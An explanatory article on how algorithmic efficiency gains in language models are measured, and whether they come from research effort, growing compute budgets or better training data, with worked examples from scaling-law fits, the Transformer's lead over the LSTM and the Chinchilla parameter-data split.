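# Whether algorithmic progress in AI comes from researcher effort or from compute scale

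## What algorithmic progress is, and the rival explanations of it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Researchers have tracked it in image recognition, game playing and, above all, language models, where by most estimates the requirement shrinks several-fold a year. The usual explanation is that researchers keep finding better ways to build and train models. One of its two serious rivals is that a handful of inventions produced most of the gain, and that their benefit grew because developers kept training larger models. The other is that the gain came from better training data. Which explanation is right affects forecasts of how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over the research.

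### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and models have anywhere from millions to more than a trillion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the model text from a huge collection and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Most published measurements of algorithmic progress leave out these later stages or capture them poorly.

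Pretraining performance is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30, and one that always gives it one in five has a loss of 1.61. No model reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

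Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in a training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) gives the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) lists 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion parameters used for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

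Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but it falls slowly. Researchers describe the fall with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many training runs. A widely used one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model can remove and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The powers α and β, the scaling exponents, set how quickly they shrink. In the best-known fit α is about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by only a fifth, and the total loss by less than that. This slowness matters a great deal for what follows. Since a small drop in loss costs a lot of compute, any invention that delivers a small drop for free is worth a lot of compute.

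### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers use that exchange rate to measure improvements in methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts a method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. The ratio of the older method's compute to the newer method's is called the compute-equivalent gain, and the older method is called the reference algorithm.

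Suppose the reference algorithm needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer method needs 10²¹, a gain of 3. If the gain is constant, it is also 3 for runs a thousand times larger, so a laboratory that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the newer method gets the model that the older one would have produced with 3 × 10²⁴. Analysts call the larger figure, training compute multiplied by the gain, the laboratory's effective compute. If the laboratory adds another invention with a constant gain of 2, and the two do not interfere, its effective compute rises to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP even though it has bought no more chips.

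Researchers have not settled whether gains are constant across compute scales, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replace the single number with a function f(C), where the newer method needs only C/f(C) FLOP to match what the older one achieves with C FLOP. A constant gain is the special case in which f is flat. In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that effective compute reduces progress to one dimension and misses any dependence on scale. They still use the concept as a helpful abstraction, as do most forecasters.

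In common usage, "algorithmic progress" includes anything that lowers the compute requirement, even better training text, so some authors prefer the term "software progress."

### A millionfold gain between two similar models

In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains why the measured rates look odd. Ho works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and was a lead author of the 2024 paper on language models. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate GPT-2's methods would need about a million times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's to reach the same capability.

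Yet the two designs are similar. Both are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and DeepSeek says its model's basic architecture is still within that framework. DeepSeek-V3 differs in being a mixture of experts, a network that uses only part of itself for each token, here 37 billion of 671 billion parameters. It also uses a more compressed form of attention, the step in which the network relates each token to earlier ones, and encodes the positions of tokens differently. Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could amount to a factor of one million.

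The size of the puzzle depends heavily on the yearly rate, because the rate compounds over six years. An earlier, more cautious estimate of threefold a year gives a factor of 729, while twofold, the bottom of Ho's own range, gives 64. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the saving for reaching GPT-2's pretraining loss at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and adds that a fuller measure would include abilities as well as loss. Part of the puzzle may therefore come from the rate and the choice of measure. But a 700-fold saving still needs explaining if most individual changes to the recipe are worth less than a factor of two, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small-scale tests.

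### Researcher effort, compute scale and better data

On the traditional view, the gain accumulates from research labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy model of this view in which each paper adds a little efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last because researchers find the easy improvements first, so progress keeps up its pace only if the research workforce grows. Ho's comparison is less of a problem for this view than it may seem. Twenty modest refinements that each double efficiency would together raise it slightly more than a millionfold, and they need not make two Transformers look very different, but it is hard to identify twenty such refinements.

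Gundlach and colleagues instead attribute most of the gain to a few inventions whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run, chiefly the move to the Transformer from an older kind of network. Developers enlarged their runs every year, so the same inventions produced larger gains, and measured efficiency could rise steadily without a steady supply of new ideas. They are addressing estimates that begin in 2012, and their argument fits Ho's own comparison of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 less well. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the move to that design can't explain the gap between the two models. Only later changes whose gains also grow with scale could explain it.

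Better data explains the pair more naturally, since two similar designs can perform very differently if they are trained on different text. The general argument comes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). GPT-2's training text consisted mostly of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and the public version of that collection holds about 9 billion tokens. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how, by 2025, open collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Many developers now add synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but is not sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

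The three explanations can overlap because they answer partly different questions. Effort is an input to research, data is one of the things research can improve, and scale dependence is a property that an improvement may have, whatever its source. For example, a better filter for web text takes research labour, counts as data, and may help large models more than small ones or the reverse. Millidge gives a case from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model tries a task and the training procedure rewards success. New algorithms helped make it work for language models, but so did better data, since models by then succeeded often enough for there to be something to reward. Patel and Han, whose experiments favour data, nonetheless think the main value of work on model design was in making very large runs possible without training breaking down. In that case, the benefit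 of researcher effort would appear as compute scale.

### Three roles of compute

"Compute" is also ambiguous. It can mean the size of the training run at which an invention becomes useful, which Gundlach and colleagues measure with f(C). An invention whose f rises steeply does little for someone who trains small models, even if its inventors share it freely.

Compute scale can also refer to experiment compute, which is used for research runs rather than the final training run. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, but said this excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or revert one component to measure what it contributes. Research can use much more compute than the final run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Some of this experimentation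 is unavoidable, because ideas that look good in a small model often work less well in a large one, and researchers have to check. Economists therefore treat labour and experiment compute as separate inputs to research, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far one can substitute for the other.

Growing budgets may also change what researchers choose to study. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have ended up with methods that favour large runs because everyone expected large runs. A researcher with a small, fixed budget has little reason to look for a method that is useful only at a thousand times the scale, and cannot confirm that it works there. If budgets stayed fixed for a long time, the field might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

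It is easy to confuse these claims. For example, if an invention helps only in large runs, it does not necessarily follow that only a laboratory with large runs could have found it, as an imaginary case shows.

### One invented innovation

Take a new training method whose gain over the older one doubles with every hundredfold increase in the older method's compute.

| Compute with the older method (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
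|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 8 | 1.25 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁴ | 16 | 6.25 × 10²² |

Suppose the method appears in 2020, when the best models are at the level of the top row, and that by 2026 they have reached the level of the bottom row, with nothing else invented in between. An analyst who compares each year's best model with the older method will correctly measure a gain that rises from 2-fold to 16-fold, or about 41 per cent a year. A colleague who tracks the compute needed to reach the top row's level of capability will, also correctly, measure a single halving in 2020 and no change afterwards.

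It is also unclear how to divide the credit for the sixteenfold gain. Without the invention, the larger budgets would have produced no efficiency gain, so crediting the inventor with the initial factor of 2 and the budgets with the remaining factor of 8 is more an accounting choice than a finding about causes. If the method is a filter for training text, the whole sixteenfold gain also counts as better data.

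Finding the method takes far less compute than getting its full benefit. A side-by-side test at the top row takes 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one forty-thousandth of the new method's run in the bottom row. A team that had to test three hundred ideas to find this one would still use less than 1 per cent of that run's compute. If every gain in the table were four times smaller, the method would need twice the older one's compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same amount at 10²⁰, and a quarter as much at 10²⁴. Any sensible researcher would then drop it after a small test, and only a laboratory that could run experiments well above 10²⁰ FLOP would see its value directly.

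Compute budgets also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Suppose the original table included a competing idea with a constant gain of 3. This would be the better idea to work on in a field whose budgets will stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the original idea's gain is 2, but the worse one in a field heading for 10²⁴ FLOP, where the original idea's gain is 16. Equally able researchers would therefore produce different inventions in the two fields. An analyst who later found that most of the inventions gave larger gains in large runs could easily attribute this to neural networks rather than to the budgets of the time.

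### What depends on the answer

Forecasts about automated research depend on a parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Eth, Davidson and Ho call it the returns to software R&D. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI software on fixed hardware would make faster and faster progress, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Estimates of r compare past efficiency gains with past growth in research effort, so they are too high if larger training runs produced much of those gains.

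## How efficiency gains are estimated from past models

Many estimates of r rest on a single historical rate. In 2024 Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. They fitted a formula to the published results of past language models rather than training old and new methods side by side, so the estimate depends on the formula's form and on which models people happened to train.

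### From 231 models to a halving time

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. The results cover three standard test collections, two of Wikipedia articles and one mostly of newspaper text. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The fit also required each model's publication date, parameter count and number of training tokens, and 231 models had all of this data. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, which excludes about 50 of the 231.

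The starting point is the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues assume that a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more text, so they replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. Substituting these into the scaling law gives

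L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

where α_year = α·α′ and β_year = β·β′. In practice they left out E, which they could not estimate well, and let A and B differ between test collections. They tried about 90 variants, fitting each to all the models but one and then predicting the one left out. Their preferred variant explains about 91 per cent of the variation in those predictions.

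The last step is to convert the fitted numbers into a halving time. Effective parameters grow at a rate of α_year/α a year and effective data at β_year/β. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two rates add. In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues give α = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. The rates are therefore 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data, which sum to 0.96. Dividing ln 2 by 0.96 gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. They report a median of 8.4 months from repeated resampling of the data, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

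The version published at the NeurIPS conference has different numbers. The preferred variant gives an efficiency doubling time of 6.1 months (90 per cent interval 3.3 to 11.3), and all the variants pooled give 7.5 months (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 22.5). The headline figure is still "approximately every 8 months", now with an interval of around 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

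Nearly all of the growth in this calculation is in effective data. This is weak evidence that better data produced the gains, because effective data grows in the same way whether the text improves or the algorithm learns more from the same text. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes move most of the gain to parameters, while the total stays fairly stable.

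If efficiency doubled every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023, it rose about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, since no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and recent inventions may do little for very small models. They also checked more directly by looking for later models that matched the loss of three well-known earlier ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. This check needs no scaling law, but it uses few models, and the result varies by a factor of 2.5 depending on which earlier model is matched.

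### Scaling, algorithms and the Transformer

Ho and colleagues use an estimate that the compute in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. To divide the credit for better performance, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory. They compared two models and calculated how much each change between them improved the predicted result, averaged over every order in which the changes could be made.

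Efficiency accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer later displaced. It accounts for only 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. The paper's summary credits scaling with 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms with 5 to 40 per cent. These shares don't show whether the efficiency gains came from new ideas, larger runs or better text, so they aren't evidence that compute drives algorithmic progress, although people sometimes cite them that way.

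To estimate the Transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues added a constant that lowers the predicted loss of the 103 Transformers in their data relative to the 127 other models. The fitted reduction is only about 5 per cent, but because loss falls slowly with compute, it corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 in the paper's first version (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 9.6 in the published version (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5). The often-quoted range of 3 to 46 comes from the first version. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 9.6 is 23 per cent of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress.

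Assuming a constant reduction largely determines how the estimated gain varies with scale. The estimated gain is 8.4 for runs of 10²² FLOP and 9.6 for runs a thousand times larger, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the Transformer's advantage rises steeply with scale.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Loss on old test collections says little about what recent models can do, so later estimates mostly use benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed

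capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k they used families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

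The estimated efficiency gain is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold gain per year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes efficiency gains as "compute multipliers", which are much like compute-equivalent gains but measured in dollars. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. In 2020, his team had estimated the yearly gain at 1.68-fold, excluding hardware and how efficiently the software ran on it. His guess for 2025 was "maybe ~4x/year".

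The table also includes two estimates by other researchers that Ho lists in the 2026 review. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others are personal judgements or spreads between methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Estimate | What it is based on | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
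| Same paper | Benchmarks, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Same paper | Matching later models to earlier ones | 10 | 2–400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 |
| Another matching estimate in Ho's list | Mostly pretraining | 16 (median result); 20 (its author's overall guess) | 2–200 for the guess |
| Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess, in dollars | 4 | not given |
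| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, all stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho's best guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes post-training, which the earlier paper deliberately left out. Ho gives the range 80 per cent credence but suggests the number isn't firm. A simple comparison gives a lower estimate of 2- to 5-fold a year, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. It seems safe to say that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling severalfold each year, but the evidence for any particular figure is poor.

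### Why a time trend does not identify a cause

In the 2024 formula, the only thing that makes methods better is the date. But the date is a stand-in for everything that was growing. Suppose that efficiency G really depends on the number of researchers R, the compute C of the largest runs and the quality of data Q:

ln G = a·ln R + b·ln C + c·ln Q

If these three grow at steady yearly rates g_R, g_C and g_Q, then ln G rises each year by a·g_R + b·g_C + c·g_Q. Fitting a time trend gives only that sum, not the separate values of a, b and c. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would look the same whether researchers produced all of it or efficiency tripled with every 4.1-fold increase in compute.

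The formula includes each model's size and training data, which should help, but how much depends on the fitted exponent. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the natural logarithm of the loss by 0.05 under an older method and by 0.075 under a newer one. Every laboratory adopts the newer method in 2018, and nobody invents anything afterwards. By 2024 compute has grown a thousandfold, so the logarithm of the loss has fallen by three times 0.075, or 0.225.

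An analyst who uses the older method's exponent of 0.05 per tenfold increase in compute will attribute 0.15 of this to compute and the other 0.075 to time. That remainder equals the effect of one and a half tenfold increases in compute over six years, so the analyst reports algorithmic progress of 78 per cent a year. With an exponent halfway between the two methods, the reported rate is 26 per cent. The rate is zero, the right answer for a period without inventions, only if the analyst uses the newer method's exponent. A data set that mixes old and new designs, as the 2024 one does, tends to give a result in between.

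Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection to the eight-month figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), drawing on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. He supposes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. The method would then record an extra tenfold improvement, about 39 per cent a year, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

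One commenter doubted that the 2024 method would make this mistake, because the data after 2018 include models of many sizes from many dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. That is correct in principle, and in the example above the fit would recover the newer exponent given enough such models. But the commenter also conceded that time and compute are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

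Ho and colleagues tried three variants with other forms of scaling exponent, including some that change over time. These predicted the left-out models about as well as the preferred variant, so the data do not rule out scale dependence. Variation in model size also doesn't separate the effect of researchers from that of data quality, since the formula has no measure of either.

### Laboratories choose how much to train

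Even a correct formula could give a biased answer, because laboratories do not pick their training budgets at random. The 2024 formula treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a term ε for how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the trend. Keeping only the data part of the formula and taking logarithms gives

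ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

and the rate of progress is β_year/β. Nobody observes ε directly, but a laboratory has some idea of its own from small experiments before it decides how much data to use.

If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fitted β absorbs some of the benefit of those methods and comes out too high, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without scaling up as far, β comes out too low and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proves that the error in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and ε, under mild conditions and provided that the correlation is not too strongly negative. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation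 of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93 per cent. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 fit overestimates the rate of progress. The fit put β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, a first-pass correction would cut it by a factor of nine. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023 would shrink to threefold. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

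The full correction is hard to believe, though. Whitfill says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues think the range of model sizes in their data may explain the gap, since most of their models fall in a range where scaling laws with different exponents have similar slopes. The correction also seems inconsistent with their direct check, which found that by 2023 developers needed between 5 and 100 times less compute to match models from 2019. The corrected rate would allow a saving of only about 1.6-fold in those four years. The uncorrected rate may be too high, but probably not by a factor of nine.

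Whitfill is right that methods differ between laboratories. A commenter on Byrnes's essay compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two openly published model families from 2023. Gopher, though older, reached the same score on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of a large efficiency gain that did not come from synthetic data or from copying a larger model. Byrnes replied that Gopher's better training text, including about twenty times as much text from books, could explain the result equally well.

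### Double counting in the industry figure

Byrnes also disputes Amodei's efficiency estimate of "~4x/year". Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data, have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. Fourfold a year compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold and suspects that much of that gain comes from counting hardware twice.

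Estimates of efficiency gains can count the same improvement twice. Suppose a company gets 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical maximum speed. It doubles the number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60, which improves the software by a factor of 1.5. The company's training compute has only doubled, and that doubling already includes the engineers' improvement. Multiplying it by 1.5 would wrongly give an effective compute of three times the old level. Double counting can also occur when a new chip supports faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training software to use it, because the gain can be recorded as both better hardware and a better algorithm. The eight-month figure avoids this problem because Ho and colleagues work from parameters and tokens rather than dollars.

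One commenter gave this picture some support by listing large training runs from 2019 to 2025. The commenter found that the share of maximum speed they reached had mostly stayed between 30 and 55 per cent, so most of the engineering had gone into maintaining that share as clusters grew. The same commenter objected that Byrnes's tally leaves out dozens of newer techniques, one of which may be worth a factor of 2. Another thought that "compute multipliers" obviously include better data, but Byrnes doubts this because of Amodei's wording.

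Others pointed out that Amodei was guessing at the current rate, not an average since 2018, which seems the better reading. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68x a year in 2020 to 4x a year in 2025, the total gain over those five years would be only about 120-fold, and some of that would come from hardware. Byrnes accepted the correction to his wording but said he would be surprised if progress had been much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find.

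As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost at $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the software more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. These factors are guesses, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presents them only as a plausible fit. The comparison is also limited to GPT-2's level of capability, so it would not show any gain that appears only in much larger runs.

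## Innovations whose benefit grows with compute

The 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2 was measured at GPT-2's level of capability. This ratio would fully describe the improvement only if it were the same for training runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025, later revised) therefore distinguish the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), from a single multiplier. C is the older method's compute, and the multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C.

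If f is flat, a test at any one scale gives its value at every scale. Otherwise, researchers have to test at many scales to find its shape, as Forethought (2026) points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The function can fall as well as rise, and it may be undefined at some scales. For example, if the older method stops improving at a loss of 3, no amount of compute will let it match a newer method at 2.9.

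### Parallel and diverging loss curves

For a well-tuned family of models, the part of the loss that training can remove often follows a power law in compute:

L − E = A·C^(−a)

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

The exponent a sets how steeply the line falls, and the coefficient A sets its height. (This A is not the A in the scaling law for parameters and data.) A newer method's gain over an older one is the horizontal distance between their lines, which shows how much more compute the older method needs to reach the same loss.

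When two methods have the same exponent a, their lines are parallel and the gain is (A₁/A₂)^(1/a) at every scale, where A₁ and A₂ are the coefficients of the older and newer methods. A small reduction in the coefficient can produce a large gain. For example, with an exponent of 0.09, lowering the coefficient by 10 per cent gives a gain of 3.2.

When the newer method has the larger exponent, the lines diverge. Setting the two losses equal gives

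A₁·C₁^(−a₁) = A₂·C₂^(−a₂)

and solving for the older method's compute gives

C₁ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) · C₂^(a₂/a₁)

Dividing both sides by C₂ gives the gain:

C₁/C₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) · C₂^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

So the gain is a power law in C₂. If the exponents a₁ and a₂ are equal, the gain is constant. If a₂ is larger, the gain grows with C₂ as long as both fits hold.

This version uses the newer method's compute as its input, whereas the formal definition of f uses the older method's. With the older method's compute as the input, the same algebra gives f(C₁) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) · C₁^(1 − a₁/a₂). Both formulas describe the same pairs of training runs, but they give different values for the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

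### The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such lines to small training runs, with E set at 1.9 throughout. For the LSTM they found A = 39.7 and a = 0.067. For a historical Transformer, close to the 2017 original, they found A = 74.9 and a = 0.089. The constant in the gain formula is then (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067), or about 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the power is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33:

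gain ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.33

where C is the Transformer's compute. The table uses the power before rounding, 0.3284.

| Compute (FLOP) | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 2.71 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

If C is the LSTM's compute instead, the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP is about 22.

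The Transformer's lead in loss hardly changes down the table, at 0.54, 0.60 and 0.50. But an LSTM needs a larger and larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to close that lead, because the LSTM's loss curve flattens with scale. If the innovation were scale-independent, the lead in loss would shrink as both methods approached E, by just enough to keep that multiple constant. An innovation that keeps a steady lead in loss therefore has a growing compute-equivalent gain.

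Because of its higher coefficient, the Transformer does worse in very small runs. By the formula, the two lines cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, below the range of the experiments. The Transformer's advantage in larger runs may come from predicting later tokens in a passage better. In an earlier comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that LSTMs matched Transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

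Some innovations barely change the scaling exponent. In the same experiments, the modern Transformer has an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the historical one. With those exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the modern Transformer's gain over the historical one by only about a third, while the historical Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises almost tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues treat the later refinements as scale-independent.

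The figure of 1,400 is sensitive to rounding. An LSTM exponent reported as 0.067 could be anywhere from 0.0665 to just under 0.0675, and with the other numbers unchanged, those limits give gains of about 2,170 and 910. In a real refit, the coefficient would also change and offset part of this difference. The paper's own figure is 1,309. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues revised the paper, their estimate of the total gain from all innovations between 2012 and 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360. The evidence that the gain rises with compute is much stronger than the evidence for its size at the frontier.

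### Dividing a budget between parameters and data

The other large scale-dependent gain in their account comes from how developers divide a training budget between parameters and training tokens. It requires no new network and doesn't change the scaling exponents α and β. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the number of parameters N must halve the number of training tokens D.

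In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any new compute (C) into larger models, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and training tokens (D) as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a model would be more than five times larger but trained on less than twice as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. Their rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most tests for the same compute.

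The best split follows from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. If a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and cuts the text by 1 per cent, the parameter term falls by about α per cent of itself and the data term rises by about β per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Combining this with D = C/(6N) gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

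where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out. The usual figure is 20. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives powers of 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for data, while their two other methods gave almost exactly one half. According to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, other groups have reproduced the roughly equal growth, although one found that better text lowers the ideal number of tokens per parameter.

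Gundlach and colleagues treat the split between parameters and data as part of the training algorithm, so they count correcting it as an innovation. To measure the gain, they assume Hoffmann's fitted law is true, calculate the loss that Kaplan's split would reach, and then calculate how much compute the Chinchilla split needs to reach the same loss. The table gives the results of their formulas, where C is the compute used under Kaplan's rule.

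| Compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla's rule: parameters, tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | 180 million, 5.4 billion | 180 million, 5.5 billion | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
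| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18 |

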